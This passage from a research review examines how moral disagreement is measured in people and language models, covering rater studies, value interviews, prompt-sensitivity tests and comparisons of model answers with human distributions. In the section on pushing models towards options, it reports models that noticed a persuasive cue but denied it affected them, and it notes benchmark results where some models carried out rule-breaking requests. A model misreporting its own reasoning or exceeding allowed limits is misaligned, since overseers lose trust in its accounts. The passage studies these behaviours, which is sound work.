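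Mushkani suggests that a neutral answer might mean that the criterion isn't visible in a picture, that the images offer equally good trade-offs, or that the prompt was too vague to produce a real contrast. Neutral answers were especially common for inclusivity and diversity. They became more frequent when the images were similar or of poor quality, but for these two criteria they remained common even among clear, dissimilar pairs. Mushkani takes this as a sign that these values are contested. That may be right, but a resident who can't see inclusivity in a picture would also leave the slider at 0, however sharp the picture. A short follow-up question after each neutral answer would have helped to distinguish these cases.

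### Matching verdicts with different reasons

People can also agree on a verdict for different reasons, and researchers can measure this by collecting the reasons too. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, an older collection of moral test questions, taking 100 from each of its five parts. Three raters from a pool of five judged each item, and so did seven language models. The three that were frontier models at the time of testing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the raters' majority verdict on 88 to 89% of items. Pairs of raters agreed with each other about 88% of the time.

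On the everyday-morality items, anyone who judged an action wrong also ticked the principles it violated, from a list of ten that included harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. To compare two sets of ticks, Machidon and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of principles that both parties ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

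If one rater ticks harm and respect, and another ticks harm and promise-keeping, they share one of the three principles ticked between them, so the overlap is 0.33. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

The average overlap in reasons was 0.42 between human raters, 0.69 between frontier models, and 0.35 between humans and models. A model's reasons therefore overlapped with a person's only slightly less than another person's did. The similarity between the models is more striking, and it means that reasons collected from all three would vary much less than reasons from three people.

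Other results show more clearly where humans and models differ. In one item, a person who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says no, "because I stole this car". All three raters rejected the excuse, and two classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every model also rejected it, but classed it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, "irrelevant" was the humans' most common classification (38%), while frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models seem to have reacted to the theft, when the question was whether it excused the driver from paying.

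Five raters are too few to support general claims about human reasons. They share a broadly Central European background, and if none of them tends to notice a principle, it will be missing from the human answers on all 500 items. Adding items would not fix that. Raters' habits in using the checklist also affect the score. A rater who ticks only harm and a rater who ticks harm, respect and justice overlap by 0.33, though they may not disagree about anything. The 0.42 therefore describes how these five people used this checklist, and a larger panel might produce a higher or lower figure.

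### Value interviews and the moral graph

A checklist limits raters to reasons that the researchers thought of. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) used a chatbot to interview people instead. It defines a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend, its opening hours are a practical matter, but wanting a place intimate enough to talk reflects a value.

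Participants chose one of three hard requests that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asked participants what the reply should take into account. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer could ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could correct.

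Next, participants judged whether one value was wiser than another. The researchers call a second value wiser than a first if someone who learns to choose by the second no longer needs the first, because the second makes clear what mattered about the first or balances it against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who made such a change, such as a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Participants answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation, and these arrows form the "moral graph". The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which ranks a value higher when arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values.

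A sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, produced 85 values and 100 arrows, in a median time of 15 minutes each. The judgements were circular in only one small loop of arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. One result hints that the method can raise the standing of views held by the people most affected, though it concerns a single value in a single scenario. Women who had had or considered an abortion expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As votes came in, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

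The ranking is designed to produce agreement, which is a problem for anyone who wants to record disagreement. GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. An arrow that 51% of voters support looks the same as one that everybody supports. Where no wiser value resolves a conflict, which happened about 4% of the time, the graph leaves the conflict out. The small number of loops is therefore weak evidence that people's values are compatible.

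The method can also produce agreement on a different question from the one in dispute. Someone who thinks siblings owe each other nothing and someone who thinks they owe each other everything might both endorse "helping him stand on his own feet" as the wiser value but still disagree about whether Dana should pay.

Klingefjord and colleagues defend the design by arguing that people's values improve as they learn, and that averaging or voting would cut this learning off. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise presents the graph as a way to find a group's "wisest values". If that is the goal, the method should look for convergence. A researcher with a different goal can keep the interviews, the cards and every "yes", "no" and "not sure" answer, and skip the ranking.

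### How the questioner shapes the answer

A transcript published by Klingefjord and colleagues shows how an interviewer's follow-up questions can turn one view into another. A participant in the abortion scenario began by writing that abortion is murder. The chatbot interviewing her asked several questions about her faith and feelings, then offered a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot asked whether she was satisfied with the card as it stood, and she said no. It then asked whether the card fitted her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said yes, but only with fellow Christians, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

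The participant's claim that abortion kills a child does not appear on the card. In the finished graph, the top value in the branch on religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which is about a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count the shift away from her opening statement as a success because it replaces ideology with something more personal. The same shift would be a serious error in a record of moral disagreement, because it removes the belief that put her at odds with other participants. Plain follow-ups such as "What makes you say that?" carry less risk than a summary that the participant has to accept or correct. Keeping the person's first answer word for word also helps.

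Wording also affects the answers of people and language models. A person who thinks generosity is admirable but not required can say yes to both "Should Dana pay?" and "Is it acceptable for Dana to refuse?" A researcher who treated one question as the reverse of the other could report a change of opinion when nobody had changed their mind. With human raters, one safeguard is to give each version to a random half of the panel and report the results separately.

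Long forms tire people. LIVS showed three criteria at a time because showing all six had caused fatigue and made the task harder to use. If the form about Dana takes five minutes, twelve cases take an hour, and the last reasons will probably be shorter and less careful than the first. A researcher could use the full form for three or four cases and ask only for a verdict and its strength on the rest. Shuffling the cases for each rater keeps fatigue from always affecting the same ones.

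### Reasons written by chatbots

Raters can also have a chatbot write their reasons for them. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed. They suspected chatbot use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted an answer into every open question, or admitted to it. On the basic five-minute survey, this test flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, the website PRISM used, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They cite earlier estimates ranging from about 21% to 46%, which come from different tasks and methods.

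The suspected answers had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others. They covered more themes but were more alike in meaning: their average similarity was 0.54, versus 0.35 for the others, where 1 means identical. Since 41 of the 46 suspected participants came from Mechanical Turk, some of this gap may reflect who uses that site. Even so, if chatbots give moral reasons as similar as those Machidon and colleagues found, raters who paste them in will make a divided population look more united than it is.

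Preventing chatbot use is harder than detecting it. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using a chatbot, including the people the test had flagged. When Xu and Malkin asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but the 8% they detected in the basic survey was only four people, so the difference could be luck. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but they estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot. There, 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A longer survey did not increase suspected use, though it took only ten minutes. All of these figures predate the general availability of AI agents that can fill in a form by themselves.

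The form about Dana could begin by asking raters not to use AI and end by asking whether they did, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay. With the raters' consent, the researcher could also log pasted text. The researcher can then calculate the split with and without the flagged raters, and leave out their written reasons when counting how many people gave each reason. Deleting every flagged answer would be too harsh, because the test can't distinguish a person who had a chatbot correct their grammar from one who had it invent their reasons.

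## Drawing moral views out of AI systems

The form about Dana also works for a language model. Researchers can put it to the same model hundreds of times in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the next. They need many answers because a single one may depend on which option came first, who tells the story, or chance.

### A procedure for one question

A researcher who wants to know how a model judges Dana's refusal could proceed as follows.

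1. Ask whether it is acceptable for Dana to refuse, and repeat the question ten times, each time in a new conversation.
2. Swap the options, so that "not acceptable" comes first, and repeat.
3. Reword the question without changing its meaning, and run both orders again for each wording.
4. Change the narrator. Dana tells the story in one version, her brother in another and an outsider in a third, with the same facts in each.
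5. Show the story with no answer options and read what the model writes.
6. Run everything again with reasoning switched on, so that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
7. Report how often each answer came up, both overall and for each version.

Steps 1 to 3 follow the protocol that Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied to 22 models. They used three forms of each question, two orders and ten repeats, which makes 60 answers per dilemma, and averaged over the versions:

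p(a | x) = (1/6) Σ_z p(a | z)

Here x is the dilemma, a is an answer, and z is one of the six combinations of form and order. With three narrators, and reasoning both on and off, Dana's case requires 360 answers plus the free text.

The average across both orders can mislead if the researcher reports nothing else. Suppose a model picks "acceptable" all 30 times when that option comes first and never when it comes second. The average is 50%, which looks like an even split between two moral verdicts, but the model picked the first option every time. Separate results for each order would show this.

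### Sampled answers and first-token probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then draws one.

Sauter and Schirmer sampled answers, meaning they let the models write and counted the results. This method works with any chatbot and can capture refusals and conditional answers. But if an answer has a 10% chance of appearing each time, ten repeats, like a panel of ten raters, will miss it about 35% of the time. The counts also depend on the temperature setting. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so a model split 51 to 49 between two answers gives the same one every time and its record looks unanimous.

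A researcher can instead label the options 1 and 2, ask for the number alone, and read the probability of each number before the software draws one. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used this method on five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. In each model, the two numbers together averaged at least 98% of the probability. One query gives an exact figure, but the method misses anything the model would have written after the number, such as "only if she never promised". It also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, and models sometimes reach a different conclusion when they can. Some companies don't provide the probabilities, which is why the study leaves out Anthropic's Claude.

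Neither method measures strength of opinion, any more than a 60–40 split among people does.

### Rewording a dilemma and changing who tells it

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much the presentation of a dilemma affects a model's verdict. It uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that supplied the brother question. A language model produced 11 edited versions of each post, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) gave 129,156 verdicts on who was at fault. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the one the same model usually gave on the original post.

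Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models contradicted themselves on 4 to 13% of posts when they judged the same text three times. Changes of viewpoint flipped 24.3%. The models were least stable on ambiguous cases, which matter most for studying moral disagreement. Editing changed 54% of "no one at fault" verdicts, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party.

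The 24.3% combines two different edits. One had an outsider tell the story and call the writer "the main person", and 27.3% of verdicts flipped. The other kept the first person but replaced the forum's usual question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?", and 21.3% flipped. This second edit changes the question more than the viewpoint, because a person can be at fault without deserving the insult. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a new viewpoint can subtly change how intentions or relationships come across. The 24.3% shows that the models are sensitive to how a story is told, but it probably overstates the effect of viewpoint itself.

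Other edits added a line meant to sway the verdict, and these flipped it 10.8% of the time. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him when his closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

Letting the other party tell the story is a harder test than any of these edits. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model to argue about moral questions. Swapping the order of the options reversed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and only 6.6% after. But when the trained model read each party's account of a conflict, it still sided with whoever was narrating in 44.0% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training.

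In Dana's case, both narrators should end by asking whether it is acceptable for Dana to refuse. If each asked "Am I in the wrong?" instead, a model could answer no to both without contradicting itself, since it may be acceptable both for Dana to refuse and for her brother to ask.

### Answer options, instructions and free text

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used 100 unedited posts and changed only how they asked for the verdict. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything, changed 22.5%. Showing only the post, with no instructions, changed 55.0%.

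On a larger set of 1,200 edited and unedited posts, the structured protocols, which told the model to give a verdict, agreed on 67.6% of cases. Only 35.7% of model and case pairs kept the same verdict across the three alternatives (explanation first, system prompt and no instructions), largely because of the free-text responses. On the unedited posts, the three structured protocols produced matching verdicts 64.8% of the time.

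Free text is also harder to score. A language model sorted each reply into one of five verdicts, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed on only 66.1% of replies. They agreed on 88.7% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the writer. Some of the apparent change in verdicts probably reflects disagreement about what the replies meant.

The models still answered very differently when they had no instructions. They gave no verdict in 21.0% of cases, compared with 0.2% when they had to explain first and 2.0% under the system prompt. Verdicts that blamed only the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice instead. Someone who studied only the models' forced choices would think them much harsher than an ordinary user would.

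### Newer models and reasoning

Companies have since replaced those four models, and tests of later ones are more reassuring about the effect of wording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine out of ten dilemmas. With only ten pairs, the true rate could be about 20 points lower. *ABHBench* (2026) found no significant effect of option order in most models, except OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, where order mattered in roughly 9% of scenarios. Moral choices were more stable than other choices in all the models it tested.

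Reasoning doesn't reliably make verdicts steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, and 19.4% of their verdicts flipped. Verdicts matched across protocols in 37.9% of cases where the models' written reasoning always included some re-checking, and in 76.2% of cases where it never did. Re-checking may not cause the instability, since different models tended to re-check the same dilemmas, presumably the hard ones. Sauter and Schirmer found that reasoning made little difference to their results. In the ten-dilemma test, two models that had been perfectly consistent across wordings each became inconsistent on one pair when reasoning was on. But reasoning reduced the number of dilemmas where DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied with a person's demographic details from three in ten to one. It seems best to report answers with and without reasoning separately, and not to treat either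 set as the model's real view.

### Testing whether choices fit a ranking

A model's answers must also be consistent across different questions. If it judges breaking a promise worse than hurting someone's feelings, and hurting feelings worse than favouritism, it should judge breaking a promise worse than favouritism. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking of wrongs can match the model's choices.

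Wasson and colleagues tested in three ways whether a model's choices fit a ranking of wrongs. Choices fit a *weak ranking* if there is one order of wrongs that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. They fit a *decisive ranking* if the model follows that order at least 90% of the time. They fit a *mixture of rankings* if the choice probabilities could come from drawing a complete ranking at random for each choice, as if from a population whose members each have their own ranking. The invented figures below show how choices can pass one test and fail another.

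| Promise-breaking worse than hurt feelings | Hurt feelings worse than favouritism | Promise-breaking worse than favouritism | Weak | Decisive | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | No | No | No |

The row with two 100% figures fails the mixture test. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put promise-breaking above favouritism, so the last figure could not be 50%. The 67–67–33 row could come from three people who rank the wrongs promise–feelings–favouritism, feelings–favouritism–promise and favouritism–promise–feelings. Each person's ranking is consistent, but their majority votes form a cycle.

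The real test used seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Its six blocks ranged from severe to mild, and each contained one example of each kind. Five models compared all 21 pairs in each block in both orders, producing 60 sets of choices. Of these, 36 fitted a weak ranking, 8 a decisive one (6 of them from GPT-5.2) and 13 a mixture.

These results are poor for a system meant to weigh moral values, but they are far from random. Only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns of 21 choices (0.24%) fit a ranking. The weak test is also easy to fail, because one circular triple out of 35 is enough, and 15 of the 24 failing sets had only one.

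The effect of presentation order is more worrying. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations. *ABHBench* found much smaller order effects, perhaps because a ranking of seven items changes as soon as one close comparison crosses 50%. But some of the changes were large. In one block, Grok ranked a woman who swerves her car to hit a squirrel as the worst, followed by a morgue worker who eats pizza off a corpse. With the order reversed, Grok ranked those two as the least bad, and the worst was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman.

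Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid these differences. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a weak ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini's average fitted a mixture although none of its separate sets did. Averaging can create this fit but never remove it, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate ones. Wasson and colleagues name the three as GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, but in their detailed results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking in the fourth block, so the third model appears to be Gemini.

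All these choices came from first-token probabilities with reasoning off, so they don't show whether reasoning would produce a more orderly ranking. The choice of examples may also partly explain the shared ranking, because in every block people had rated the physical harms as more serious than the disloyal acts.

### Pushing a model towards each option

Real users rarely ask a neutral question. Someone who asks about Dana may add that they sympathise with her, or with her brother. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured the effect of such remarks by asking each question plainly, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. They used a task about which group of people to save from death, a test of social stereotypes called BBQ, and a set of everyday dilemmas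 called DailyDilemmas.

On average, the cues moved choices by 15.0 percentage points in the life-saving task, 17.7 in BBQ and 12.3 in DailyDilemmas. Repeating the plain question moved them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, a single sentence about what a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed how often DeepSeek chose one option from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which side the sentence took.

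The paired cues also reveal differences that a plain question can't. When a model showed no detectable preference at first, it was significantly easier to push one way than the other in about 44% of cases in the life-saving task and 39% in BBQ. Correcting for the large number of tests lowers the BBQ figure to 29%. Two models that both answer 50–50 about Dana could therefore behave quite differently once users take sides.

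Some cues backfired, shifting answers in the opposite direction from the one intended. This happened in 17.7% of significant effects in the life-saving task and 10.5% in BBQ, but almost never in DailyDilemmas. Blandfort and colleagues asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of the trials they checked from cases where the cue backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. This is good evidence against relying on a model's own account of its choices. Some of the denials could still be accurate, because the cue shifted the overall rate and nobody can tell which individual answers it changed.

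With reasoning on, personal appeals had much less effect in the life-saving task and slightly less in BBQ. But showing the model three earlier choices that all favoured one group had more than three times as much effect in both tasks as it did with reasoning off. In their written reasoning, the models often treated those examples as clues to a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Forced choices between two groups are also very different from ordinary advice, and Blandfort and colleagues describe their audit as a measure of choice behaviour, not of values.

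### Stated values and actual choices

Researchers could ask a model directly what it values instead of posing dilemmas. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers predict a model's choices. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire that describes people with different priorities and asks how similar the respondent is to each. The answers are used to score ten values, including security, power and benevolence. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 situations from Reddit, where each action expressed a different value. In one, a separated father plans to take his young son to his new partner's house, and the mother can insist on being consulted, propose a meeting or stress the fun the boy will have.

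Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.41 for 47 Americans who did the questionnaire and a shorter set of situations. With just ten values to compare, the gap between models and people probably means little. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for asking about cases. Rewriting the instructions also changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices, by an average of 9.3% compared with 2.5%.

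GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the options, and an action meant to express power or tradition may read as bad advice. A model that picks the most sensible option would then appear to value benevolence.

### How models differ from one another

In the same study, every pair of the ten models had a correlation of at least 0.99 across the ten values, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. These figures compare totals over thousands of choices, so two models can pick "benevolent" options equally often without picking them in the same situations. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, pairs of models gave the same verdict on the same post only 63 to 77% of the time.

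Larger differences appear when a user asks a model to do something questionable. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports results from Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 scenarios by Benedict Brady. In one, a doctor wants help bypassing the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. Claude models leaned most towards duties and rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of requests that broke them. Grok 4.2 was the most inclined to judge actions by their results and carried out requests that other models refused. GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and deferred to what the user wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most when its system prompt told it to reason from either rules or results.

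Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored the replies by majority vote, so the benchmark partly measures how those companies' models classify one another. It also measures willingness to act, which is different from a moral verdict. A model might judge the doctor's plan wrong and help anyway, or think it defensible but refuse because of a company rule. These differences are between models in their default state, before anyone assigns them personas or combines several into a council.

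### Telling a view from a refusal or an artefact

A stable view should stay the same when the question changes in ways that don't matter morally, such as the order of the options, but it may reasonably change when morally relevant details do. Sauter and Schirmer tested morally relevant changes by spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, answers also shifted, but people responded most to the relative, while most models responded most to the benefits. So a model whose verdict on Dana changes when she has promised to pay can still have a stable view that depends on the promise, whereas a verdict that changes when "acceptable" moves from first place to second is an artefact of how the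 question was asked.

A trained refusal to take sides is harder to identify. A researcher can check for one by asking about a clear case in the same format, such as one in which Dana secretly spends money that her parents left for her brother's fees. A model that gives no verdict there either is probably avoiding moral verdicts in general. If it condemns the theft but only sets out both sides of the original case, it may have been trained to stay neutral on disputed questions, or its answers may be divided for some other reason. The answers alone can't show which. Developers' published rules can help. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for honesty standards well above ordinary human ones, and this fits Claude's behaviour on Philosophy Bench. The researcher can still force a choice afterwards, but should record it separately from the model's refusal to take sides.

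Suppose the procedure gives these results for one model with reasoning off:

| Version | Answers | Acceptable | Not acceptable | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana narrates | 60 | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| Her brother narrates | 60 | 22 | 36 | 2 |
| An outsider narrates | 60 | 48 | 10 | 2 |
| Free text, all three narrators | 30 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The model answered "acceptable" in 71% of the forced choices, but most verdicts went against Dana when her brother told the story, and over half of the free-text replies gave no verdict. The researcher should report that this model has no stable view of Dana's refusal, and that it leans towards accepting it unless her brother is the narrator.

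## Comparing model answers with the spread of human answers

A researcher can measure how far a model's answers to the question about Dana differ from people's. People read the story in an outsider's words, so the fair comparison is with the model's answers to the outsider's version. Of those 60 answers, 48 were "acceptable", 10 were "not acceptable" and 2 gave no verdict. Of the 100 people, 60 answered "acceptable" and 40 answered "not acceptable".

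### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is the gap between the human and model shares for one verdict:

gap = |P_H(acceptable) − P_M(acceptable)|

Here P_H is the share of people and P_M is the share of the model's answers. For Dana, the gap is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20.

Total variation distance takes every answer into account:

TV = ½ Σ_y |P_H(y) − P_M(y)|

The sum runs over all answers y and is halved because it counts each shift in share twice, once for the answer that gains and once for the answer that loses. For Dana, the result is ½ × (0.20 + 0.23 + 0.03), or 0.23. This is slightly more than the gap because the model sometimes gave no verdict. With only two possible answers, the two measures are always equal.

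The gap and the total variation distance can differ more on the full form, where 45 people chose "acceptable", 28 chose "not acceptable" and the other 27 gave no verdict. A model that answered "acceptable" 45% of the time and "not acceptable" 55% of the time would have a gap of 0 but a total variation distance of 0.27. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can omit a view even when the distance is tiny. For example, 3 of the 100 people rejected the question. A model that never rejected it but otherwise matched people's answers would have a distance of only 0.03.

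Reasons need a different measure. Suppose a researcher lists the values that people mention when they explain their verdicts, such as autonomy or care. Normalised entropy measures how varied the mentions are:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k / ln K

K is the number of values on the list, and p_k is the share of mentions that go to value k. The entropy H is 0 if every explanation cites the same value and 1 if the mentions are spread evenly over the whole list. A model could match the human raters' entropy while citing different values, because entropy measures only how varied the mentions are.

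### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

Russo and colleagues used the gap and entropy to compare models' answers with verdicts from the Reddit forum that supplied the brother question. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's framing. They then asked it three times whether each retelling still looked like a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% it never flagged, to reduce the risk of models repeating verdicts from their training data. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, or 32 per dilemma.

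The retelling was also meant to stop models from favoring the narrator. On the original posts, models matched the commenters well when over 90% of them backed the narrator, but much less well when over 90% were against. After the retelling, models matched the commenters about equally well in both cases.

However, the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. In a check with 100 people, readers of the two versions mostly agreed (86–92%) on facts such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. Nobody checked whether the retelling changed people's verdicts. If a narrator can sway both people and models, some of the measured gap comes from the difference in text.

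Russo and colleagues asked ten models, all since superseded, to give one answer for each human judgement. The best single models, from OpenAI, differed from the human answers by about 0.25 on average, although the detailed results put one of them, o1, at 0.23. A council, which drew each answer from a randomly chosen model, had an average gap of 0.22. The models matched people well where people nearly all agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council, because the models often kept giving the same verdict.

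### What counts as a large gap

Some of any gap is luck. If n people and n model runs each say "acceptable" with the same probability p, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

√(2/π) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 32 answers on each side and an even split, even a perfectly matched model would have an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. The models' gap of 0.34 on divided cases is far larger, so they do misrepresent those cases. Across all the dilemmas, which fall almost equally into five bands of agreement from 50–60% to 90–100%, a perfectly matched model would have an average gap of about 0.08.

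For comparison, on the same mix of dilemmas, a crude program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would one that ignored the story and answered "acceptable" exactly half the time.

| Source of the answers | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Perfect match, 32 answers each (calculated) | about 0.08 |
| Value profiles | 0.08 |
| Council of models | 0.22 |
| Single OpenAI models | 0.23–0.25 |
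| "Acceptable" half the time, whatever the story (calculated) | about 0.25 |
| Majority verdict every time (calculated) | about 0.25 |
| Demographic personas | 0.27–0.29 |
| Other single models | 0.29–0.34 |

An average of 0.25 is therefore unimpressive, and it doesn't show what kind of mistake a model makes. The results by level of agreement are more useful, because they show that the models did better on clear cases than on divided ones, the reverse of what the program that ignores the story would do. This supports the claim by Russo and colleagues that models tend to collapse towards a single verdict.

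### The variety of reasons

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. A language model extracted 3,783 distinct value expressions from the human and model explanations, and software and five reviewers sorted them into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, but the models cited a few of them heavily, above all autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of their mentions and 5.5% of people's.

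The difference within a single dilemma was smaller. Average entropy was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If K in the formula is the full list of 60 values, people's answers were as varied as if they had used about ten values equally, and models' answers as if they had used about seven. Part of the difference may also be stylistic, since models tend to use standard moral vocabulary in their explanations and forum commenters often don't.

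Even when a model's verdicts closely match people's, its reasons may differ. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that five models judged a case of whistleblowing much as people did but attributed different motives.

### Asking one model repeatedly

The easiest way to get a spread of answers is to ask one model the same question many times. This works poorly if the model nearly always gives the same answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, in which people's preferences were graded but models' were almost deterministic. More randomness helps a little. When Russo and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's average gap fell from 0.34 to 0.25. But it would be a coincidence if the resulting mix of verdicts matched the mix in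 a population.

Asking the model to estimate the spread seems to work better. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. They asked the models for either one answer or the probability of each possible answer, and scored the results with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the American survey, asking for probabilities reduced the divergence from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. For Dana, this would mean asking the model what share of people would accept her refusal. The reply is a prediction about people, so a researcher should record it separately from the model's own verdict.

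### Councils of models

A council's answers can be divided even if no member's own answers vary. If three models always accept Dana's refusal and two always reject it, the council accepts it 60% of the time, which matches the population exactly. Adding a sixth model that always accepts it raises the share to 67%, though the original five models' answers haven't changed. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about any equally weighted mixture, where splitting one component into two gives its view more influence.

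The council's advantage over its members is also partly automatic because, apart from sampling noise, the gap for an average of several models can't be larger than the average of their separate gaps. In this study the ten models' gaps averaged about 0.29, so the council's gap could be no larger than that. It was 0.22, a real but small improvement on the best single model.

How much a council adds depends on how different its members are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had already labelled. He counted a model as wrong when it departed from the human majority, and calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

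n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine models (k = 9) and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors (φ = 0.391), the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from the same human labels, were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters across three datasets. Choosing one model per family didn't help. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies.

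In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models judging chatbot replies provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. If that still holds, a council of the best current models may be less varied than one that includes weaker models.

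None of these were moral questions, and the evidence on moral questions is mixed. On the ethics items that Machidon and colleagues used, pairs of frontier models agreed on 91% of verdicts, only slightly more than pairs of people (88%). On the Reddit posts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models agreed with one another much less often. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models give different weight to considerations such as loyalty. It also found that more capable models were further from a representative sample of Americans, though its author calls the results preliminary because the samples were small. So a council may capture some moral variety, but these studies don't show that the variety reflects the views of any particular population.

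### A match on average can hide errors about groups

Even a council that matched a population exactly could be wrong about the groups within it, as in the example of eldest children and younger siblings. Wu and Bodhwani's original figures, which give the share of each of two equal groups that favours an option, show how large the differences hidden by an overall match can be.

| | Human share | Model share | Distance |
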